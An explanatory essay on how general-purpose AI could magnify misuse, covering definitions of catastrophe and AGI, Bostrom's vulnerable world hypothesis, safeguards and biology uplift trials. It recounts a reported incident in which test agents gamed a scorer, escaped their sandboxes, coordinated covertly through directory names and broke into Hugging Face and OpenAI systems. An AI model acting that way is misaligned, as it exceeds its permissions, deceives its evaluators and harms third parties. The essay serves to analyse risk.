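# How artificial general intelligence and self-improving AI could magnify the harms of misuse

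## What misuse, catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence mean

People already use artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud strangers, break into computer networks and spread propaganda. Some researchers and AI companies argue that misuse would do much more harm if an AI system matched people at most mental work, especially if it also helped to build more capable successors (recursive self-improvement). They argue that misuse would then grow from a local danger into a danger to humanity.

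A fair part of the disagreement about this claim is about words. "Catastrophic" can mean fifty people injured or a billion dead. An AI system can meet one respectable definition of artificial general intelligence and fail another. Some of the best-known warnings about self-improving machines are not about misuse.

### Misuse and its neighbours

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of three categories of risk from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The report is a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Its category for misuse, "malicious use", includes scams and faked sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

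Their next category is malfunction, in which a system unintentionally hurts someone, for example by inventing a fact or writing flawed code. The category ranges from ordinary accidents to loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that no person intended and people have no clear way to stop or correct them. The last category is systemic risk, the harm that comes from a whole society adopting the technology, such as lost jobs or a slow weakening of people's judgement. No single actor causes this harm, so there is no culprit to catch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and are incomplete.

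Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for deciding how much protection its frontier models (the most capable at a given time) need, defines misuse more narrowly, as the risk of threat actors using "critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". A threat actor is a person, group or state that intends harm. A capability is critical if it could raise the risk of severe harm when the developer takes no precautions. Google tracks three kinds under misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. A con artist who uses a cloned voice is misusing AI under the first definition, but the harm is far less severe than Google's definition requires. Google's definition is more useful for a question about danger to humanity, although it leaves out at least one important case,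 discussed below.

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Exfiltrating a model means copying its weights out without permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, monitoring requests, checking who the users are and closing accounts. A company can maintain these while the model runs on its own servers. Once the weights are released or stolen, the new holder may be able to remove any safeguard that came with them, as Google acknowledges, and nobody can recall the copies.

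Misuse and loss of control involve nearly opposite behavior by the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. A perfectly obedient system would remove most of the worry about loss of control, but it would also obey a murderer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, whom Bengio and colleagues cite as early sources of concern, worried about machines escaping human control. They may have been right, but the case about misuse needs a separate argument.

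Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems should be free. This starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once that person can no longer stop the system.

### Three cases at the boundary

A criminal who asks a chatbot for a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays is misusing AI, on the ordinary definition. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers now use AI in their operations. The conversation alone doesn't determine whether a request is misuse, because an engineer testing the hospital's defences might ask for much the same program. Safeguards strict enough to refuse both people would hinder the engineer's work. If an honest programmer asked for a backup tool and the chatbot's faulty code destroyed the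 files, the hospital would suffer a similar loss without any misuse.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. On 16 July the company, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself). It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the attack came from its own agents, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

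OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for fetching software packages. On 8 July, agents stuck on their exercises began using the service to leave one another messages, which they wrote into directory names. They also reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the service.

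Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found valid access credentials for Hugging Face exposed online and shared them with the others. The next day an agent found that a rigged dataset would make the platform's servers return unrelated data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

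OpenAI reports that agents then attacked the company's own research network and gained administrator access to a computer cluster there. A security alert on 19 July finally prompted an investigation, and staff began to stop the runs.

The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to solve, and their written reasoning shows them looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Many agents already had the code they needed but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the campaign did not improve their scores. Agents also noted in their reasoning that the activity was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

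No person ordered the attack, so it was not misuse. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. People did make decisions that let it happen, notably to run the tests with reduced safeguards, but carelessness is not an intention to harm. The attack also seems to fall short of loss of control, which by definition requires that no clear way back remains. Nobody was usefully directing the agents for eleven days, but people stopped them once they understood what was going on. The fairest description seems to be a malfunction that escaped containment and that people then corrected. In February Bengio and colleagues had judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The break-in does not refute that judgment, but it makes it less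 reassuring.

The incident is still relevant to misuse. A criminal could deliberately attack Hugging Face with the same skills that the agents used to cheat on a test, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. To Hugging Face, the malfunction at another company at first looked like an attack by an unknown enemy.

Suppose that a head of state orders an obedient AI system to take over the army's communications, fabricate evidence against judges and identify the officers likely to resist. This too is misuse, because a person chose the harm and nothing malfunctioned. Existing lists of misuse cover it poorly. Bengio and colleagues have no separate heading for a seizure of power among their malicious uses, and Google's three kinds of critical misuse cover it only to the extent that the ruler relies on hacking or manipulation. The usual safeguards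 are also a poor fit. Identity checks keep out strangers, but a head of state may be a lawful customer or own the system. The ruler may sincerely believe that the country needs saving, but it would be odd to let that belief decide whether this is misuse, since many people who deliberately do great harm to others have held it.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

California has set a low, legally binding threshold for catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as Senate Bill 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Governor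 Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI.

The law also limits the kinds of conduct that count. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of its developer or user. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, so an estimate of risk under that definition could not be used as an estimate of misuse. The Hugging Face agents carried out a cyberattack and got around their developer's controls, which is conduct the law covers, but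 an incident that injures nobody meets the threshold only if it causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher threshold. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), his essay on technologies that could make mass destruction easy, defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. With roughly 8.2 billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths, some 25 million times California's figure. Google refers to "severe" harm without giving a number.

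Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Short of extinction, the damage must be permanent, so even a billion deaths would not amount to an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two outcomes that people could live through: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous. A ruler whom nobody could ever remove might arguably bring about something like disempowerment with few deaths, though one human being would still be in charge.

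Extinction is much harder to cause than disaster because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. An argument that something would cause extinction therefore has to explain how the harm would spread, why every attempt to stop it would fail, and why no group would survive and recover. Sienicki and Sienicki propose this as a way to break down scenarios and do not use it to estimate probabilities. It also helps in reading the evidence on misuse. If a trial showed that a chatbot helps amateurs handle a virus, that would be evidence for an early step, and each later step would need its own evidence.

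### What counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues define it slightly more strictly, as a system that performs at or above human level on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Whether a system qualifies depends on which people it is compared with and how many gaps in its abilities are acceptable.

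*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of treating AGI as a yes-or-no question. Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The higher levels are Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman. The level below Competent is Emerging, where the paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, knowledge and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored below 60% overall and zero for storing memories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial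 agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do.

An assistant that drafts contracts, writes software and translates better than the median professional, but retains nothing from one day to the next, could plausibly pass as Competent AGI, because that level requires most tasks and tolerates some gaps. A strict reader might object, since Morris and colleagues stress the ability to learn new skills. The assistant could never score above 90% on the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it would probably fail Legg's test too, because people can typically remember the previous day. An assistant that was as good as an ordinary person at everything and outstanding at nothing would be a minimal AGI, but it would fall short of Competent when compared with people who have the skill in question.

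None of these definitions measures danger. An AI system could fall short of AGI because of its poor long-term memory and still lock a hospital's files.

The leading AI systems of 2026 were strong but uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues called their abilities "jagged" because the systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. That score doesn't show what the models of late 2026 could do. The index also gives little idea of how well a model could attack a network, because its projects are commissions such as design, animation and data analysis. The agents at Hugging Face are better evidence of that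 ability.

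## Why a general-purpose system would make misuse worse

The argument from generality is about what a malicious person could do with a system that is good at nearly everything. The Hugging Face break-in was a different kind of case, because no malicious person was behind the agents that carried it out.

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them lack the skill, the labour or the accomplices to do it.
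3. A general-purpose AI system could supply all of these, and in many fields at once.
4. Copying such a system is cheap, so a great many people could end up using one.
5. More people would therefore attempt mass harm, more attempts would succeed, and the worst would do more damage.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a study of how smaller wars could feed much larger disasters, break down the harm from catastrophic terrorism in a way that matches the conclusion:

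expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The expected harm from catastrophic attacks is the product of three factors: the attempt rate (how often people try one), the success rate (the chance that an attempt works), and severity (the harm a successful attempt does). Doubling all three would make the expected harm eight times as large. But if one factor stays close to zero, large increases in the others add little harm, and most objections to the argument are claims that one factor will stay that low.

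Someone planning mass murder needs to know about the weapon itself, but also about suppliers, equipment, secrecy and what to do when something fails. A program limited to chemistry, however powerful, would leave most of that to the attacker, while a general system could help with all of it. A general system could also help the attacker compare attacks from different fields, so blocking one kind of attack would achieve less if another remained open.

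The premise about labour depends on how many copies of a system can run and how fast they work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei writes that if the copies simply follow instructions, they are in effect a country of mercenaries.

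Copying a model's weights costs very little, but running millions of copies is expensive. OpenAI paid to run the 1,200 or so agents on the message board in July. A lone attacker with a downloaded model could probably afford a patient adviser and a few assistants, while a state or a large company could afford millions of copies. Amodei similarly distinguishes between small and large actors. He worries about small actors where destruction is much easier to cause than to prevent, because there are so many of them. He worries about the largest actors when it comes to seizing power, because that requires overcoming everyone else. He also points out that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane many people are willing to be.

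### Motive and ability

Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Someone who could release a plague is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. Amodei suspects that the people most able to do such things may even be less likely than average to want to.

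There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent. Aum tried to produce Ebola and anthrax under a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but failed.

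Amodei worries that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give a loner the ability of a virologist without the virologist's reasons for restraint. He imagines a model providing something like technical support, walking an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months and helping to fix whatever goes wrong. This would be much more useful than a list of facts. He takes the underlying fear from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

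Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between ability and the motive to do harm. Amodei replies that this is a selection effect. If an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, whatever the unskilled majority may want. That is correct, but it means skilled attackers would dominate the record of successful attacks with or without the correlation, so the record can't confirm it. Amodei's better evidence is that crimes which need little ability, such as school shootings, do attract people with little ability. The argument doesn't depend on the correlation, however. It requires only that few people now have both the motive and the skill, and that AI would spread the skill.

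### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The same worry applies to technology in general, not only AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

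Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard might try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would make it too. A government might close every physics department, but people would try to guess why. It might confiscate batteries and ban glass, but some people would have hidden a supply. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, harsh policing and constant surveillance eventually hold together what is left of society.

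The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global coordination. People's motives also vary so widely that there are always a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

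Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | Who brings about the devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with unusual motives, because the means have become easy | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors with ordinary motives, because they have strong incentives to use a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
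| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary gain | A much worse version of global warming |
| 0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

The argument from generality is about one way a Type 1 vulnerability could arise. Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligent machines as Type 2a, because a developer might launch an unsafe system for fear that a less careful rival would launch one first. The harm in that case would come from loss of control rather than misuse.

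Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on a trade-off between how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. In Bostrom's example, if a semi-skilled team of five had to work for a year to make one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. AI could make an existing technology Type 1 by making it easier to use. If an AI system could do the work of four members of the team and train the fifth, one determined person could carry out a project that now requires a small organisation.

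Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,200 people worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 has the skill to carry out some terrible attack, and that skill and motive are unrelated. Among 8,200 people with the motive, the expected number who also have the skill is about 0.08, so most likely nobody has both. If AI extended the skill to one person in ten, the expected number would be 820.

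The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and it may include people who would press a button but would not spend a year in a makeshift laboratory. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and warned about the drawbacks of relying on stronger government to prevent that.

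### Would enough people try?

Few terrorists have sought mass death. Groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, as Kempkey and colleagues point out, and indiscriminate slaughter would put all of that at risk. Lone attackers have no supporters to lose, but they may not be interested in mass death either. Amodei calls this the best objection to the case on biological weapons and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A germ may well infect the person who releases it, can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and offers little to someone with military fantasies. The work could take months, even with an AI system giving directions, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

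Amodei finds this "very flimsy protection", partly because violent people change their methods. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and then declined, while mass shootings became more common. No change in technology explains the shift, and the killers seem to have copied one another. Biological attacks might never become common, but the methods murderers prefer now are a poor guide to what they will prefer later. Ideological terrorists can also be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

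*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers cases in which a military or a corporation, rather than terrorists, intends to kill on a vast scale.

The fewer killers a disaster requires, the less reassuring it is that few people are willing to kill. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that one person is enough to cause devastation when many people have access to a sufficiently powerful technology. Bostrom considers a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats it as about equally likely that each attacker could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is then uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only three-tenths of one power of ten, so it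 would prevent disaster in a narrow range of cases. Bostrom estimates that it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

So the argument would survive if there were half as many potential mass murderers as its proponents fear, but it would be much weaker if there were a thousand times fewer, and nobody has a good count. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks that if millions of people had the means for several years, one of them might well carry out a major attack, which could cause millions of casualties. Kempkey and colleagues are more guarded. They call an AI-driven rise in attempts a "realistic possibility" in the near term and "likely or probable" later, if AI systems that can act for themselves become capable enough and reach such groups. They do not estimate how large the rise would be.

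### Hands, materials and the weakest step

Bomb-making manuals have been available for decades, and no surge of sophisticated attacks has followed. Kempkey and colleagues take this as evidence that execution, rather than knowledge, has been the main obstacle. An attacker has to obtain materials, build something that works and deploy it before anyone notices. Nuclear terrorism is the extreme case, because advice alone cannot supply enriched uranium. The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that terrorists would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or its collapse.

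The usual reply is that AI, unlike a manual, can answer questions and adapt its instructions to the materials at hand. A human mentor can do this too, but every conversation with another person risks exposing the plot to an informer or the police. Kempkey and colleagues argue that an AI system combines the flexibility of a mentor with the secrecy of working alone. If so, AI would reduce the need for accomplices, who have been a weakness of conspiracies as well as a source of labour.

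How much this matters depends on which steps AI can help with. Here is an example with invented numbers. An attack needs three independent steps. Without AI, the attacker has a 0.1 chance of managing the first, a 0.1 chance of managing the second and a 0.01 chance of managing the third:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that AI raises the chance of each of the first two steps to 0.9 and does nothing for the third:

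0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

The attack is now 81 times as likely to succeed. But even perfect help with the first two steps could not raise its chance of success above 1%, because the step that AI doesn't help with has only a 1% chance of success. An alarming report about a chatbot and a reassuring report about laboratory skills could therefore both be accurate.

The 1% limit applies to each attempt. With 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 1% without AI and about 56% with it. If AI also led many more people to try, a physical bottleneck that would stop nearly every attacker might still fail to stop them all.

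Unlike the steps in the example, those in a real attack are unlikely to be independent, because a person competent enough to pass one step is probably better than average at the next. The chance of success without AI would then be higher than the product of the separate chances, and the multiplier from AI would be smaller. An attacker may also get more than one try. Ten independent tries at the third step would raise the chance of passing it from 1% to nearly 10%, if the materials lasted and nobody noticed.

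AI might eventually help with the third step too. Kempkey and colleagues cite laboratory work in which AI agents planned chemical syntheses and carried them out with robotic equipment. They also judge that current agents can't get past the screening of chemical purchases by themselves, defeat strong physical security or place a device inside a guarded building. The systems Amodei has in mind would order materials and direct experiments, and could pay people to do what a computer can't. Hiring people would bring back some of the risk of exposure that using AI is supposed to remove.

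Practical skill can also spread without AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They think people learn things in war zones that software alone does not teach, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures. A group with both veterans of war zones and a capable AI system would have fewer gaps in its abilities than a lone amateur with a chatbot or a band of fighters without one. Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen that combination, but they expect that existing routes for passing on skills could produce it.

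### General models and specialised tools

Generality may be the wrong concern, because in biology, specialised design software could affect the severity of the worst attacks more than a chatbot that explains known methods. A 2024 US Department of Homeland Security report, which Kempkey and colleagues quote, makes a similar distinction. It found that language models lowered the barrier to traditional biological agents by offering protocols and troubleshooting. Making enhanced or novel agents with advanced design tools would probably still take expertise at most stages in the near term, and most likely in the medium term.

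On that view, general models mainly let more people do what experts already know how to do, while specialised tools increase what the experts can do. The two could reinforce each other, because a sufficiently good general system would have the expertise needed to operate a specialised tool. That would weaken the objection considerably, although the general system would first have to reach that level of skill. Severity matters so much here because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains, biological agents can reproduce, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster, which a cloud of sarin could not.

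The longer record of computer security suggests that superhuman ability in one narrow task need not lead to disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that specialised programs for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and they became standard defensive tools.

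A program that finds flaws does not go on to plan and carry out a break-in. The agents at Hugging Face did both, which illustrates what generality adds. The stakes in computer security are usually lower than in biology, however. Amodei ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described the risks to computer security as real and present and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

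### Could the model simply refuse?

Unlike a manual, a general model can sometimes detect what a user is trying to do and refuse to help, and broad knowledge should make it better at this. Anthropic trains its Claude models never to assist with biological weapons. It also runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to such weapons. On some models, the classifier accounts for close to 5% of running costs. Users still find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's restrictions. Amodei argues that extracting one fact, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, proves little, because an attacker would need detailed help for weeks or months. Long conversations make AI more useful than a manual, but they also give the safeguards many chances to work.

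Narayanan and Kapoor are much less hopeful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that refusals are brittle and likely to remain so, because whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get into someone's account. The attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees who have revealed personal details, and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A request for the email alone doesn't indicate whether it is for marketing or fraud, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) likewise concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical.

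The phishing example seems to apply less to the most lethal attacks. Sustained help with growing a dangerous pathogen is a much more unusual request than a persuasive email, so refusals may work best where society most needs them. An attacker could still divide the work into harmless-looking pieces or spread it across several models. More seriously, the attacker could use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Companies may also weaken their own protections. Classifiers cost money, and Amodei fears that firms will drop them to undercut one another.

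### A bottleneck outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the argument from generality. They expect AI to help attackers and do not expect model developers to prevent it, but they reject the conclusion that more attacks will therefore succeed. An attack also depends on steps outside the model, and they think society should concentrate its defences there. Email filters, safer browsers, secure operating systems and trained staff work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, the defences would be checks on purchases of materials and orders for synthetic DNA. In the three-step example, they would make the third step as hard as possible rather than try to block the first two.

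Their broader thesis is that AI will change the economy slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to it, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects arrive gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan's case about misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to strengthen the defence in time, so it does not need that inference. They acknowledge that attackers, unlike companies, don't have to spend years reorganising their work around a new tool.

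A bottleneck outside the model protects people only if somebody maintains it, and maintenance is patchy. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026 no US federal rule required suppliers to screen their orders. Amodei wants mandatory screening as well as safeguards on models. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening and criticise governments for neglecting it. They expect AI-assisted hacking to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

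Generality makes Kapoor and Narayanan's programme harder to carry out, because each field needs its own defences. Email filters do nothing against a pathogen, and DNA screening does nothing against an attack on a power grid, but a single general model could help attackers in all of these fields. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that restricting models is even more fragile, because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could undo the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

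## What trials and real attacks show about AI's help to attackers

The three-step example used invented numbers, but researchers have measured some real ones, mostly in biology experiments with volunteers and from records of real computer break-ins. In biology, the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with written tasks but only a little, if at all, in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, some criminals and spies already have AI agents do most of the work in their attacks, and the newest models can break into a well-defended test network without human help.

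### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the increase in what someone can do with an AI system over what they could do without it. The most reliable way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people, decide by lot who may use AI, set everyone the same task and compare the success rates:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A result of 1 means AI made no difference. The people without AI normally have the internet, because a real attacker would have it too. The ratio means little without the success rates. A rise from 1% to 3% is an uplift of 3, while a rise from 60% to 75% is an uplift of only 1.25 but adds far more successes. The trial also measures only one of the three factors in expected harm, the success rate, and usually for only part of an attack. It doesn't measure how many people would try.

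A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that a model attempts by itself, is much quicker to run but leaves out the human user. Companies' records of misuse cover real attackers and victims, but nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI.

In early 2024 the RAND Corporation and OpenAI each scored written work on biological threats by people who had a language model and people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups, but the models they used are long out of date.

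### Novices in the laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

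Participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instruction, and participants could retry as often as they liked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those safeguards.

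The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift, which is the ratio of these two rates, is 0.79, but this estimate is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

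The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is not very reassuring.

Most of the other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and met the threshold. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across four of the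 tasks, the researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached 21 of them.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. The model estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than one registered in advance, but this one's result fits the pattern of the separate tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

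Hong and colleagues hope the upper limit of 2.62 will be used in arguments about policy, but it applies only to novices using mid-2025 models on separate tasks. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or equipment, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do both, but might get help from AI.

Even a large uplift in laboratory work would not raise the overall danger by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These forecasts are opinions rather than measurements, but a less than proportional increase makes sense because laboratory work is only one step of an attack.

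### Why novices did better on paper

AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on a range of problems relevant to biological security. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one long task, with or without AI.

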